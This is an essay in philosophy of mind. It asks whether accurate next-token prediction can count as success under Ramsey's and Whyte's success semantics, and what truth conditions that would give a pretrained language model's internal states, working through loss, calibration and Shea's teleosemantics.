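# Can accurate next-token prediction count as success in Ramsey's theory of belief?

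## Ramsey's account of belief and how a language model is pretrained

Success semantics is a theory of what determines what a belief is about. It grew out of a remark by Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, that a simple belief is true in just those conditions in which the behaviour it produces is useful. The theory is hard to apply to language models because in pretraining, the first phase of training, a model's only task is to predict the next piece of a text, which it learns to do very well. If usefulness fixes what a belief is about, and the only useful thing such a model does is predict text, then the patterns of activity inside it may be true or false only of what the writer will put next, and not of the cities or illnesses the writer describes. This is the corpus-directed reading, named after the corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model.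 On the rival, world-directed reading, at least some of these patterns have truth conditions about the things described. Which reading does the theory support, and can predicting text correctly count as success in Ramsey's sense at all?

The training task alone does not settle this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares models with people: natural selection favors leaving descendants, yet humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helped. A model might likewise track truth as a means to prediction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the inference from "its makers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy". Their warning has less force than usual against success semantics, though, because that theory ties what a state is about to what counts as success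 for the system that has the state. If predicting text is the only success a model has, the theory itself puts the text into the truth condition, and no fallacy is involved.

### The chicken and the caterpillars

Ramsey's remark comes from Ramsey and Moore (1927), *Facts and Propositions*, a symposium in which Ramsey set out an analysis of belief and G. E. Moore commented on it. Ramsey's usual example is the judgment that Caesar was murdered. He wanted to explain how what he called the mental factors, such as the words or images in the mind of the person judging, are related to the objective factors, such as Caesar and murder. He thought truth posed no further problem. To call it true that Caesar was murdered is to say only that Caesar was murdered, so anyone who has explained what makes a judgment the judgment *that Caesar was murdered* has already explained when it is true. A theory of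 what beliefs are about is therefore also a theory of their truth conditions, meaning how things must be for a belief to be true.

Ramsey's easy case is a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now avoids eating them. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is linked to poison because it would be "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". More generally, he held that any actions that are useful if and only if *p* may be called a belief that *p*, which is true if *p*.

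The "only if" is important and easy to overlook. Avoiding poisonous caterpillars saves the chicken from illness, but avoiding harmless ones means it misses a meal. Without that loss, avoidance would do no damage in either case, and we could infer nothing about poison from it. The chicken loses something only if it has some use for a caterpillar. Ramsey did not state this condition or explain what usefulness consists in.

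In a footnote, Ramsey addresses the worry that a belief might be useful without being true. On his account, he wrote, "it is useful to believe *p*" has to mean "it is useful to do things which are useful if, and only if, *p*". Doing such things is useful exactly when *p* holds, so the whole phrase is equivalent to *p*, and a belief of this kind is useful if and only if it is true.

Ramsey limited this idea to the chicken's kind of belief. He said that he did not want to belittle that kind but preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words, or possibly in images or other symbols, and consciously assert or deny. He gave a different account of these, on which a person believes that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b* by having names for *a*, *R* and *b* connected in the mind, with a feeling of belief attached. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes Ramsey to say explicitly that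 one should not extend the approach to beliefs in words. But in the 1927 text Ramsey only excluded such beliefs from the chicken formula and did not argue that it would fail for them. His closing remarks even give some support for extending it, since he took the meaning of a sentence to depend on the actions that asserting it would lead to, though he admitted that his pragmatism was "very vague and undeveloped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* says that Ramsey gave a pragmatist analysis of both kinds of belief, and reports that later commentators, Dokic and Engel, extend his causal theory to all beliefs.

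A language model doesn't fit clearly on either side of this division. Its inputs and outputs are all words, which makes its states sound like the kind of belief Ramsey set aside. But these states are patterns of activation that nobody asserts or denies, and in that respect they are closer to the chicken's belief.

### Whyte's version for all beliefs

J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction in 1990, and philosophers usually mean his version when they speak of success semantics. On his definition, which Nanay quotes, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that, whatever desire the belief is combined with, the action they cause together will fulfil that desire. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* restates the principle in terms of a possible state of affairs that would be sufficient for the fulfilment. Whyte's version replaces the unexplained usefulness in Ramsey's account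 of the chicken with the fulfilment of a desire. It also treats a belief as a state that combines with desires to cause behaviour, rather than as the behaviour itself.

Suppose a man believes that the stew in his fridge is poisoned. He wants to stay well, so he leaves it alone. This would fulfil his desire whether or not the stew was poisoned, so we can infer almost nothing about what he believes from this one pairing of desire and action. Suppose he also wants to get rid of the rats in his cellar. The same belief leads him to feed them the stew, which kills them only if it is poisoned. If he wants to prove to the police that his cousin is trying to kill him, he takes a sample to a laboratory. Poison in the stew would make all of these actions succeed, so the belief is about poison. The word "any" in Whyte's principle is important because a single desire leaves too many possibilities for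 what the belief is about.

Because the principle concerns what *would* fulfil the desires, it also covers false beliefs. If the stew is fine, the rats live, the laboratory finds nothing, and the man's belief still has the truth condition that the stew is poisoned. (Critics object that even a true belief guarantees nothing if, say, the cellar door is locked.)

The theory has to include desires because a belief alone leads to no particular behaviour. Ramsey recognised this when discussing beliefs expressed in words. He wrote that believing a given thing does not always produce the same action, and may produce none at all outside particular circumstances. The man with the stew leaves it on the shelf or carries it to the cellar depending on what he wants. Until we specify what he wants, there is no fact about whether his action succeeded, and we cannot apply the theory.

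The theory must then also explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. The natural answer, which mirrors the account of belief, is that a desire is for an outcome *O* if it combines with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about *O* if those beliefs were true. Whyte uses a principle of this sort for many desires. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* notes that this principle makes the fulfilment of desires depend on the truth of beliefs. But the truth of beliefs is what the theory set out to explain.

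This circularity leaves the contents of beliefs and desires undetermined. A woman who opens a kitchen cupboard may believe that it holds biscuits and want biscuits, or believe that it holds tea and want tea. Both pairs satisfy the two principles, since in each case the action would fulfil the desire if the belief were true. The principles constrain how her belief and desire fit together, but not which belief and desire she has, so something else has to fix the content of at least a few desires. Whyte proposes a class of basic desires whose content is settled, without mentioning beliefs, by what ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led there. *Success Semantics*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, reports the objection that this account too can seem to presuppose the content it should explain.

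The same constraint holds when we apply the theory to a language model. We need something to stand in for the satisfied desire, and we have to specify it without first saying what the model's internal states are about. Pretraining supplies an obvious candidate, accurate next-token prediction, which is attractive mainly because we can define it in one line of algebra.

### Pretraining, step by step

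A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises the vectors layer by layer, mixing into each one information from the tokens around it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, this mixing allows the network to connect "it" with "class". These temporary patterns of activation are the model's internal states, and they are the states that would have to be true or false under success semantics.

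After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probabilities add up to one. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens.

To train the network, developers collect a corpus, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. They run passages through the network, which predicts the next token at each position, and the right answer is the token that follows in the passage, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 999 predictions, and nobody has to label anything by hand.

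The penalty for each prediction is the loss:

loss = −ln *p*(next token | the tokens before it)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the passage reads "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.02 to "Sydney". If the document continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105. If the writer got it wrong and the document continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the document's next token, whether or not that token makes the sentence true.

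Then comes the adjustment of the weights. For every weight in the network, an algorithm works out how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × rate of change of the loss with that weight

Developers repeat this over millions or billions of examples, and the average loss falls.

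*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) analyses an idealised model that could represent any function of its input. Its loss on the training data is lowest when the probability it gives a token after a given string equals the share of that string's occurrences in which the token comes next. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears fifty times, followed by "Canberra" forty-five times and "Sydney" once. The best possible probabilities are then 0.90 for "Canberra" and 0.02 for "Sydney", and even the ideal model has a loss of 3.91 on "Sydney" in that one document. Perfect pretraining would therefore reproduce the writers' mistakes at the rate the writers made them.

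Real models necessarily fall well short of this ideal, because most long strings occur in the corpus once or not at all, which leaves no frequencies to copy for most of the text a model will process. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, that their capacity to do so is limited, and that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. So the loss formula defines success exactly, but we can learn very little from it about how a model succeeds.

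When developers stop training, they fix the weights. The frozen model still turns text into probabilities for the next token, and it can write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. People now compute a loss only when testing the model, and a good prediction doesn't change the weights. The model's internal states vary with each passage, but the dispositions that produce them stay as they were at the end of training.

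### Pretrained models and the assistants built from them

Few people talk to a model that has only been pretrained. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate such models, calls them base LLMs and distinguishes them from instruct LLMs, which have gone through a further stage called post-training. Some developers end pretraining with "mid-training" on a smaller and typically specialised set of texts, which still counts as pretraining because the task is the same.

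*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. If someone requests a poem about autumn, a base model might write one, but it might just as well write nine more requests, as if the first were an item on a school worksheet. Millière and Buckner call the base model "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Post-training turns it into a conversational product such as ChatGPT.

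Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with the responses they want. A model trained only this far would be a borderline case, because its loss is still the next-token loss used in pretraining, but the text it predicts was chosen by people for its helpfulness.

The later stages of training measure success by the whole answer, either by whether people prefer it or by whether it is correct, rather than by whether the model predicts the next token a writer used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Direct preference optimization uses preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Some developers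 also reward correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A theory that derives truth conditions from success may well have different implications for a model after such training, so the pretrained model needs to be assessed separately.

Current models go through many of these stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning for one 16-billion-parameter model. The base model still matters to the finished assistant. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites work from 2025 suggesting that models acquire many of their capabilities in pretraining, and that common post-training methods mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first attempt.

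Researchers can also compare the two conditions directly, since some developers publish the base model along with the models trained from it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they represent, compares such pairs. The developers of OLMo 2 7B, one of the models in the study, released a copy after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. OLMo 3 7B offers a sharper contrast, because one version applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

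## Whether correct prediction can do the job of a satisfied desire

Desires and their satisfaction do several jobs in Whyte's theory. Satisfaction sorts outcomes into successes and failures, and for basic desires it does this without any mention of what the agent believes. While a desire lasts, it combines with beliefs to cause behaviour. Satisfaction also reinforces: an agent that gets what it wanted becomes more likely to do the same thing when the desire returns. If low loss is to stand in for a satisfied desire, it has to do these jobs, or we need a version of the theory that can manage without some of them. (Whether a language model has desires in the full sense is a separate question. The theory needs only something that plays their part.)

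### Whyte's basic desires

Whyte started from Bertrand Russell's idea that a satisfied desire goes away, meaning that it stops influencing what the agent does. Going away is not enough for satisfaction, because, as Wittgenstein objected, a desire can go away without the person getting what they wanted. A blow to the stomach may take away someone's wish for cherries, but that person did not want the blow. Shojaeenejad, who wrote the Alberta thesis on success semantics, gives the example of a disgusting video that ends a late-night appetite.

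Whyte's remedy was to add reinforcement. Someone who loses their appetite to a disgusting video won't look for another one the next time they are hungry, but someone who finds an all-night restaurant will probably go back. So a state is a basic desire for an outcome *O* if *O* would

- make the state stop influencing behaviour, and
- do so in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to *O* when the state next arises.

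Whyte uses the word "would" deliberately. Fred Dretske, whose work on learning is close to Whyte's, relied on what had actually reinforced an animal's behaviour in the past. Whyte's account depends only on what would reinforce it, so it covers "swampman", a standard philosophical example of a physical duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has never eaten anything, but he can want food, because eating it would end his hunger and he would learn where to look next time.

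Whyte himself thought that the definition leaves out some satisfied desires and counts some unsatisfied ones as satisfied. Suppose Prema wants to possess cherries, and someone slips some into her handbag while she isn't looking. She has what she wanted but doesn't know it, so her desire may persist, and she doesn't become more likely to repeat anything she did. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries and can't tell them from a good imitation. If she eats the imitation, her desire ends and she goes back to the same seller, although she never got what she wanted.

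Whyte replied that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy and reinforce it under normal conditions. To explain "normal", he required that whatever ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour would continue to do both however much the agent's powers of perception improved. With keener senses, Prema would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations. Whyte couldn't define normal conditions as those in which the desire goes away if and only if it gets its object, because the definition is supposed to explain what the object is. He couldn't define them as the usual conditions either, because errors might be usual if, for example, most of the cherries in the market were fakes.

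Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because we can't say what counts as an improvement in perception without assuming what the agent wants. Shojaeenejad agrees, even if an improvement is defined as an ability to tell more things apart. An ability to distinguish microscopic events has nothing to do with whether Prema wants cherries, and we pick out the ability to tell cherries from fakes as relevant because we already know that she wants cherries. Sharper senses might also change her desire, so that she wants only one particular kind of cherry. And they don't help if someone forces cherries down her throat, since she then hasn't performed an action that could become more likely.

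Shojaeenejad's solution, which the thesis supervisor, Howard Nye, has also defended, keeps Whyte's original definition but applies it to more basic desires, such as a desire for a cherry-like taste rather than for cherries. If an imitation cherry produces that taste, the desire is fully satisfied. This doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so an infant with no opinions about its own wishes can have such a desire, and so can an adult who wrongly thinks that only real cherries will do. The rest of the theory builds on these "immediate desires". Simple beliefs get their content by combining with them, further desires (such as wanting cherry juice in the fridge) get theirs by combining with those beliefs, and so on. The beliefs can be about things outside the agent, although a brain in a vat would have beliefs about the program that feeds it.

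Whatever does the reinforcing has to detect the desired state directly, so Shojaeenejad infers that immediate desires must be for states of the agent itself. But those states don't have to be experiences, which leaves open whether a machine that feels nothing could have immediate desires.

### Low loss against the definition

We can sort outcomes by loss at least as well as by the taste of cherries, because we can compute loss without saying what any internal state is about. Prema's troubles also have no obvious counterpart in training. Imitation cherries can fool her, but the number that defines success in training also drives the changes in the weights, so there is no separate signal that could be mistaken for success.

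The weight update also resembles reinforcement, to an extent. Before it computes probabilities, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If *p* is the probability of the token that came next, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.02. If the document continues with "Canberra", training pushes the score for "Canberra" up with a strength of 0.10. If it continues with "Sydney", training pushes the score for "Sydney" up with a strength of 0.98. In both cases the token that appeared becomes more likely in that context.

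Compare this with learning by trial and reward. Suppose that the model picked one token at random according to its probabilities, and received a reward of 1 if the pick matched the document and 0 if it didn't. The simplest rule in reinforcement learning changes each weight by

step size × reward × rate of change of ln *p*(picked token) with that weight

Only the matching token earns a reward, and the model picks it with probability *p*. Averaged over all the possible picks, then,

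change from trial and reward = *p* × change from pretraining

For any single prediction, learning by trial and pretraining move the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02, learning by trial would on average be fifty times slower, because the model would have to produce "Sydney" before a reward could strengthen it. Over a whole corpus, though, a model that learned by trial would get the most reward by always predicting the most common continuation, whereas pretraining makes it match the frequencies of the different continuations.

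In Whyte's definition, though, reinforcement strengthens what the agent did, whereas pretraining strengthens what the model should have done. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and the document has "Canberra", the update strengthens "Canberra", which the model had not favoured. The update also shrinks as the prediction improves, and a perfect prediction, with *p* equal to 1, leaves the weights unchanged, so complete success would reinforce nothing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because in standard models of animal conditioning learning also tails off as the animal comes to expect the reward.

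The requirement that the desire goes away is a more serious problem. Hunger begins before the meal, drives the search for food and ends with eating. Nothing in a pretrained model starts before a prediction, lasts until the prediction is right and then stops. The computation ends after the last layer however good the predictions are, and the training program calculates the loss afterwards. A model could perhaps develop an internal state that tracks how unexpected a token was, since it can still access what it computed at earlier positions. But the weight update doesn't depend on such a state.

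We could treat the network and the training program together as the agent. Low loss would then be a state of the agent itself, as Shojaeenejad requires, and the mechanism that changes the weights would detect it directly. But low loss still wouldn't make anything like a desire go away, because the program moves on to the next batch of text however well the last one went. This larger agent would also exist only during training.

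Once developers freeze a model's weights, its good predictions go unscored outside tests and reinforce nothing. Whyte's condition concerns what would reinforce behaviour, and good predictions would do so if training resumed with the same loss. But training could resume with any loss. A developer could train the same weights to predict text backwards, or to put as little probability as possible on the right token. Unlike a hungry rat's brain, frozen weights don't determine what would reinforce the behaviour they produce. We could insist on the loss that the model was in fact trained with, but that appeals to its history, and Whyte's counterfactual was meant to make history unnecessary.

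### The single aim

Whyte's principle for beliefs concerns the fulfilment of *any* desire that a belief might combine with. A pretrained model has at most one thing that resembles a desire, and it never varies.

An objection in *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* helps show what this does to the theory. Whyte hoped to use a few basic desires to find the truth conditions of some beliefs, and then use those beliefs to find the content of the remaining desires. But if a belief can also combine with the remaining desires, its truth condition depends on their content too, which we don't yet know. If it can't, we can find its truth condition, but we can't use it to find the content of any other desire. Either way, Whyte's method can't give us the content of any desire beyond the basic ones.

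This objection doesn't apply to a pretrained model, because it has only one desire, so "any desire" just means that one. But we then lose the means of narrowing down what a belief is about, which in the poisoned stew case was the variety of the man's desires.

Shojaeenejad makes a similar point with Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat. We can describe a simple thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. But the same device could be connected differently to regulate the brightness of a lamp or the level of a water tank, so nothing about its workings makes its state a belief about temperature. If someone adds equipment that lets it order fuel, along with different goals, such as ordering when the fuel tank is a quarter full or only when it is empty, its states have to work in combination with those goals, and fewer interpretations fit.

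A pretrained model, like the simple thermostat, has one aim, but its behaviour is far more varied. This variety matters because of how defenders of success semantics separate one belief from another. Nanay explains that a belief may combine with two others to produce one action and with two different ones to produce another. We can treat these cases like simultaneous equations and take the belief's content to be its constant contribution to the success of those actions. This method requires different actions, but it isn't obvious that it also requires different desires.

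Suppose a model is processing a crime story in which the cousin has poisoned the stew. One internal state might help it predict that the rats die, that the laboratory finds arsenic and that the police make an arrest. Together, these different predictions rule out many interpretations of the state. But the man's successes were events of different kinds, with little in common except the poison, while the model's successes are all matches between a probability and a token. However many of them we collect, they all occur where the text treats the stew as poisoned. The model's single aim therefore still allows its states to have truth conditions, but one candidate will always be about the text.

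The missing variety might come from the writers. A model predicting the moves in a record of a chess game would do better if it took account of both the position and what the player wants, since a father who is letting his daughter win makes different moves from one who is playing to win. The model's state for the position might then combine with its state for the player's aim, much as a belief combines with a desire. But the desire belongs to the player. If the model predicts that the father will give away his queen and he does, the prediction succeeds, whichever of them wins the game.

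### Success without a desire

If a model has no state that plays the full role of a desire, a weaker notion of success might still be enough. Ramsey's formula for the chicken mentions usefulness but not desire, and prediction fits it surprisingly well. Suppose a passage reads "The hen ate the caterpillar and was soon", and the only likely continuations are "ill" and "well". If the model gives each a probability of 0.50, its loss is 0.693 whichever comes next. If an internal state shifts the probabilities to 0.90 for "ill" and 0.10 for "well", the loss falls to 0.105 if "ill" comes next and rises to 2.303 if "well" does. The state is therefore useful if and only if the next token is "ill".

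We had to add the condition that the chicken has some use for a caterpillar, but prediction needs no such condition, because the probabilities sum to one. Any probability the model assigns to one token is unavailable to the others, which increases its loss when one of the others appears.

Ramsey's formula doesn't specify what an action has to be useful for. Ramsey could leave this out because everyone knows roughly what is good for a chicken. Predicting well or badly is neither good nor bad for a model unless we have already decided that low loss is good for it. Accurate prediction is useful to developers, but so is a model that writes working code. Prediction can therefore meet Ramsey's condition, but the condition gives us no reason to choose prediction over anything else the model might do.

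An interpreter could settle the matter by stipulating the task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, attributes this approach to a 2023 paper by Harding. The researcher then alters an internal state and checks whether performance on that task gets worse. Next-token prediction meets this standard trivially, but so does any other task a researcher can score. Suppose a document wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that expects "Sydney" there succeeds if the stipulated task is prediction and fails if it is geography. Two researchers could then assign different truth conditions to the same state without either being mistaken.

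This does little harm in an experiment, since a researcher has to measure something. But as an account of what the states are about, it relies on the interpreter's intentions, which are the kind of mental states that success semantics was meant to explain. Shojaeenejad makes a related complaint about the proposal to escape Whyte's circle by relying on independent evidence of what people want. The proposal would turn success semantics from a theory of what makes a state a belief with a certain content into a method for attributing beliefs.

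The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines success without appealing to desires or interpreters. On his account, which Williams applies to language models, an outcome of a behaviour counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to behave that way. Shea allows for three processes that can stabilise such a disposition: natural selection, contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Frogs, for example, snap at small black flying things. Catching these things sustained the disposition only because they were mostly flies, or at least food. So a frog that catches a drifting speck of dirt has failed, even though the speck is small, black and airborne.

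Pretraining is a kind of learning from feedback, and Williams concludes that a purely pretrained model has the function of predicting the most probable next token. Training on human ratings differs because raters may mark an answer down for being false, and its falsehood then helps explain which dispositions survive. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly compares training to evolution, and holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss.

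Shea's account avoids most of the difficulties that low loss has in meeting Whyte's definition. It doesn't need a state that goes away. The successes that matter are in the past, so freezing the weights makes no difference, and a single aim is acceptable because the account has no clause about desires. Williams describes training as changing the weights when the model's best guess was wrong. This is a simplification, since the weights still change slightly after a good prediction whenever *p* is below 1. But the weakness of that update is no longer a problem, because a disposition that training mostly leaves alone is one that training has preserved. If updates on other text disturb the disposition, the loss on passages of the same kind goes up and later updates tend to restore it.

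A drawback of this account is that success depends on a model's history. If a random process happened to produce an exact duplicate of a trained model's weights, the trained model would have successes and failures and the duplicate would have none, although both would give the same probabilities for every text. Whyte's account avoids the corresponding result for swampman. The drawback seems minor for language models, because nobody comes across billions of suitable weights by chance and developers can usually say how they trained a model. But less extreme problem cases do occur. For instance, developers sometimes make a new model by averaging the weights of several others, and its dispositions may not be ones that any training process stabilised.

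Shea's is the only one of these substitutes that prediction meets for a reason that doesn't depend on our choosing it. Adopting it changes the theory, because a state's truth condition becomes the condition under which it contributes to the kind of outcome that training stabilised, with no desire involved. Philosophers can still disagree about what that condition is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* holds that models trained on the board game Othello build internal representations of the board because these help them predict moves. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also ties a model's functions to how it learned, but denies that next-token pretraining can give it functions that involve the world.

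## Which predictions count as successes

On Shea's account, accurate prediction can count as a pretrained model's success because it helped shape the model's dispositions. But a model could be accurate about the next token, about how likely each possible next token is, or about how the rest of the text will go. In success semantics, a state's truth condition depends on what counts as success, so these standards can give the same state different truth conditions. The truth condition also depends on whose text the model has to match.

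### One token or the odds

Suppose a phrase continues with token A in 70% of cases and token B in the other 30%. One model gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

| Prediction (A / B) | Loss if A comes next | Loss if B comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

The 0.9 model does better every time A comes next, which is most of the time. But it gains only 0.251 on each A and loses 1.099 on each B, so its average is worse. No prediction has a lower average loss here than 0.7 and 0.3. (If we had both models write by always choosing the likeliest token, we couldn't tell them apart, because both would write A every time.)

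If success means a low loss on the current token, a state's truth conditions concern that token, as in the sentence about the hen and the caterpillar. A state that raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7 is then true if and only if A comes next. The loss formula seems to support this reading because the loss on a single training example is lowest when the prediction matches the target, as Gomes and Shyam (2024) point out in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*.

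By this standard, a model that correctly gives A a probability of 0.7 is in error 30% of the time, even if nothing in the preceding text could have helped it do better. The standard also gives the same truth condition to a state that raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7, which improves predictions on average, and a state that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, which makes them worse.

Success semantics already had this difficulty with people who are less than certain. In *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Tang (2014) imagines that Ida believes *p* to degree 0.5 and accepts a bet that pays her $500 if *p* is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action gets her what she wants if *p* is false, so the theory seems to give her belief the wrong content. Whyte's solution is that a partial belief's truth condition is whatever would suffice for the success of the actions it would cause if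 it were a full belief (a certainty).

Tang, in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, objects that a belief of degree 0.7 couldn't be a certainty and still be the same state. Besides, we can't say which certainty it would be unless we already know what the belief is about. This is a practical problem for a language model. If a state gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, we could turn it into a certainty that A comes next or a certainty that B does. We could always choose the most likely token, but that rule doesn't work when A and B each get 0.5.

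Suppose instead that success means a low average loss over all the occurrences of the phrase. The truth condition is then about the share of occurrences in which A comes next, which I'll write as *r*. A state that raises A from 0.5 to 0.7, and so lowers B from 0.5 to 0.3, changes the average loss by

−*r* ln(0.7/0.5) − (1 − *r*) ln(0.3/0.5)

This is negative, meaning that the state helps, if and only if *r* is more than about 0.603. By Ramsey's formula, then, the state is true if and only if A follows the phrase more than about 60.3% of the time. For a state that raises A from 0.7 to 0.9, the threshold is about 81.4%. Since *r* is in fact 0.7, the state that raises A to 0.7 is true and the one that raises it to 0.9 is false, which seems right.

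One drawback is that the truth condition depends on what the model would have predicted without the state. We can avoid this by requiring the best possible prediction instead of an improvement. A prediction of 0.7 is the best possible only if *r* is exactly 0.7, so that becomes its truth condition. But then almost every prediction by a real model is false, and if *r* is 0.7, predictions of 0.69 and 0.1 are equally false. It seems more sensible to measure a prediction's error by the loss it adds to the minimum, which is 0.154 for the 0.9 model and about 0.0002 for a prediction of 0.69. Accuracy then comes in degrees, which Ramsey's formula doesn't allow for.

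Tang rejects a similar proposal about people, that a belief of degree 0.7 should match an objective probability of 0.7. Someone who is 70% confident that there is food to the right might still go left, because any food on the left would be much better. They could then go hungry although their confidence matched the odds, while someone whose confidence was slightly off could go right and eat. So matching the odds is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting food, or for a low loss on a single token, as the 0.9 model shows. But it is necessary and sufficient for the lowest possible average loss, so Tang's objection doesn't apply to the average.

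### Whether a well-calibrated prediction can be false

A model is well calibrated if things it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. On the single-token standard, 30% of such a model's predictions of 0.7 are false. Tang holds that partial beliefs cannot in general be true or false, so on that view the question of whether these predictions are true doesn't arise.

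They can also be false if we judge by average loss, because a calibrated model's errors in different contexts can cancel out. Suppose that half the occurrences of our phrase are in novels, where A follows 90% of the time, and half are in contracts, where A follows 50% of the time. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 is well calibrated, because A follows 70% of the time overall. But 0.7 is too low for novels and too high for contracts. The model's average loss is 0.611, compared with 0.509 for a model that uses the right probability for each.

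To rule out this kind of error, we would have to require the model to give the right odds after every possible text, not just on average. A model that did this couldn't make a false prediction by the standard of average loss, however often an unlikely token came next.

### The rest of the text

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a next-token predictor defines the probability of a single future token, and not the joint probability of several. But we can run the model again on each longer stretch of text and multiply the results, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out:

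*p*(whole text) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × *p*(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because the loss is a logarithm, the losses on all the tokens of a document add up to −ln *p*(whole text). Millière and Buckner accordingly describe language modelling as learning a probability distribution over sequences of text. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) measures a model's quality by the total variation distance between the distribution over whole sequences that its predictions imply and the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

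Two states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. For example, two texts might each report draws from an urn, with the writer putting the ball back each time. One writer says at the start that 55% of the balls are red. The other says they tossed a coin to choose between an urn with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and don't know which they have. Before the first draw, the best probability for "red" is 0.55 in both texts, since the average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55.

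Now suppose that the first ball is red. In the text about the known urn, the best prediction stays at 0.55. In the text about the unknown urn, a red ball is evidence for the 80% urn, whose probability rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.55 = 0.727

The best probability for another red is then

(0.727 × 0.8) + (0.273 × 0.3) = 0.664

If the first ball isn't red, the best probability for red on the next draw falls to 0.411. The difference between the known and unknown urns grows over longer stretches of text. Ten reds in a row have a probability of about 0.0025 with the known urn and about 0.054 with the unknown one. A model that always predicted 0.55 for the unknown urn would make the best possible prediction on the first draw, but its average loss on the second would be 0.688, compared with a best possible average of 0.656.

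If success depends only on the next token, states that lead to a prediction of 0.55 have the same truth condition in both texts. If it also depends on the rest of the text, their truth conditions differ, and a state can be right about the next token but wrong about the text. A state used to predict the whole text therefore has to contain more information than the next-token odds. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives further examples of states that lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the entire future.

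*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) covers sequences whose probability doesn't depend on their order, like these draws. It proves that if a model predicts the next token perfectly after every such sequence, the state it predicts from must be a sufficient statistic, meaning that it retains all the information in the sequence about the source. For the unknown urn, the state after one red draw must determine the probability that the writer has the 80% urn, which is 0.727.

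At least on Shea's account, there is a good reason to count predictions about the rest of the text. Training adds up the losses at every position, and the network uses vectors from earlier positions to make later predictions. So training can strengthen a computation at one token because that computation helps predict a much later token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that next-token prediction can teach a model longer-range structure.

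This doesn't show where the model keeps the information. The writer's explanation is still part of the input, so a model could work out again at each draw which kind of urn it is reading about. A model whose context window is too short to include the explanation can't do this. Suppose the two kinds of text are equally common and such a model can see only that one ball has been drawn and that it was red. Its best prediction is then 0.607, which is wrong for both kinds of text.

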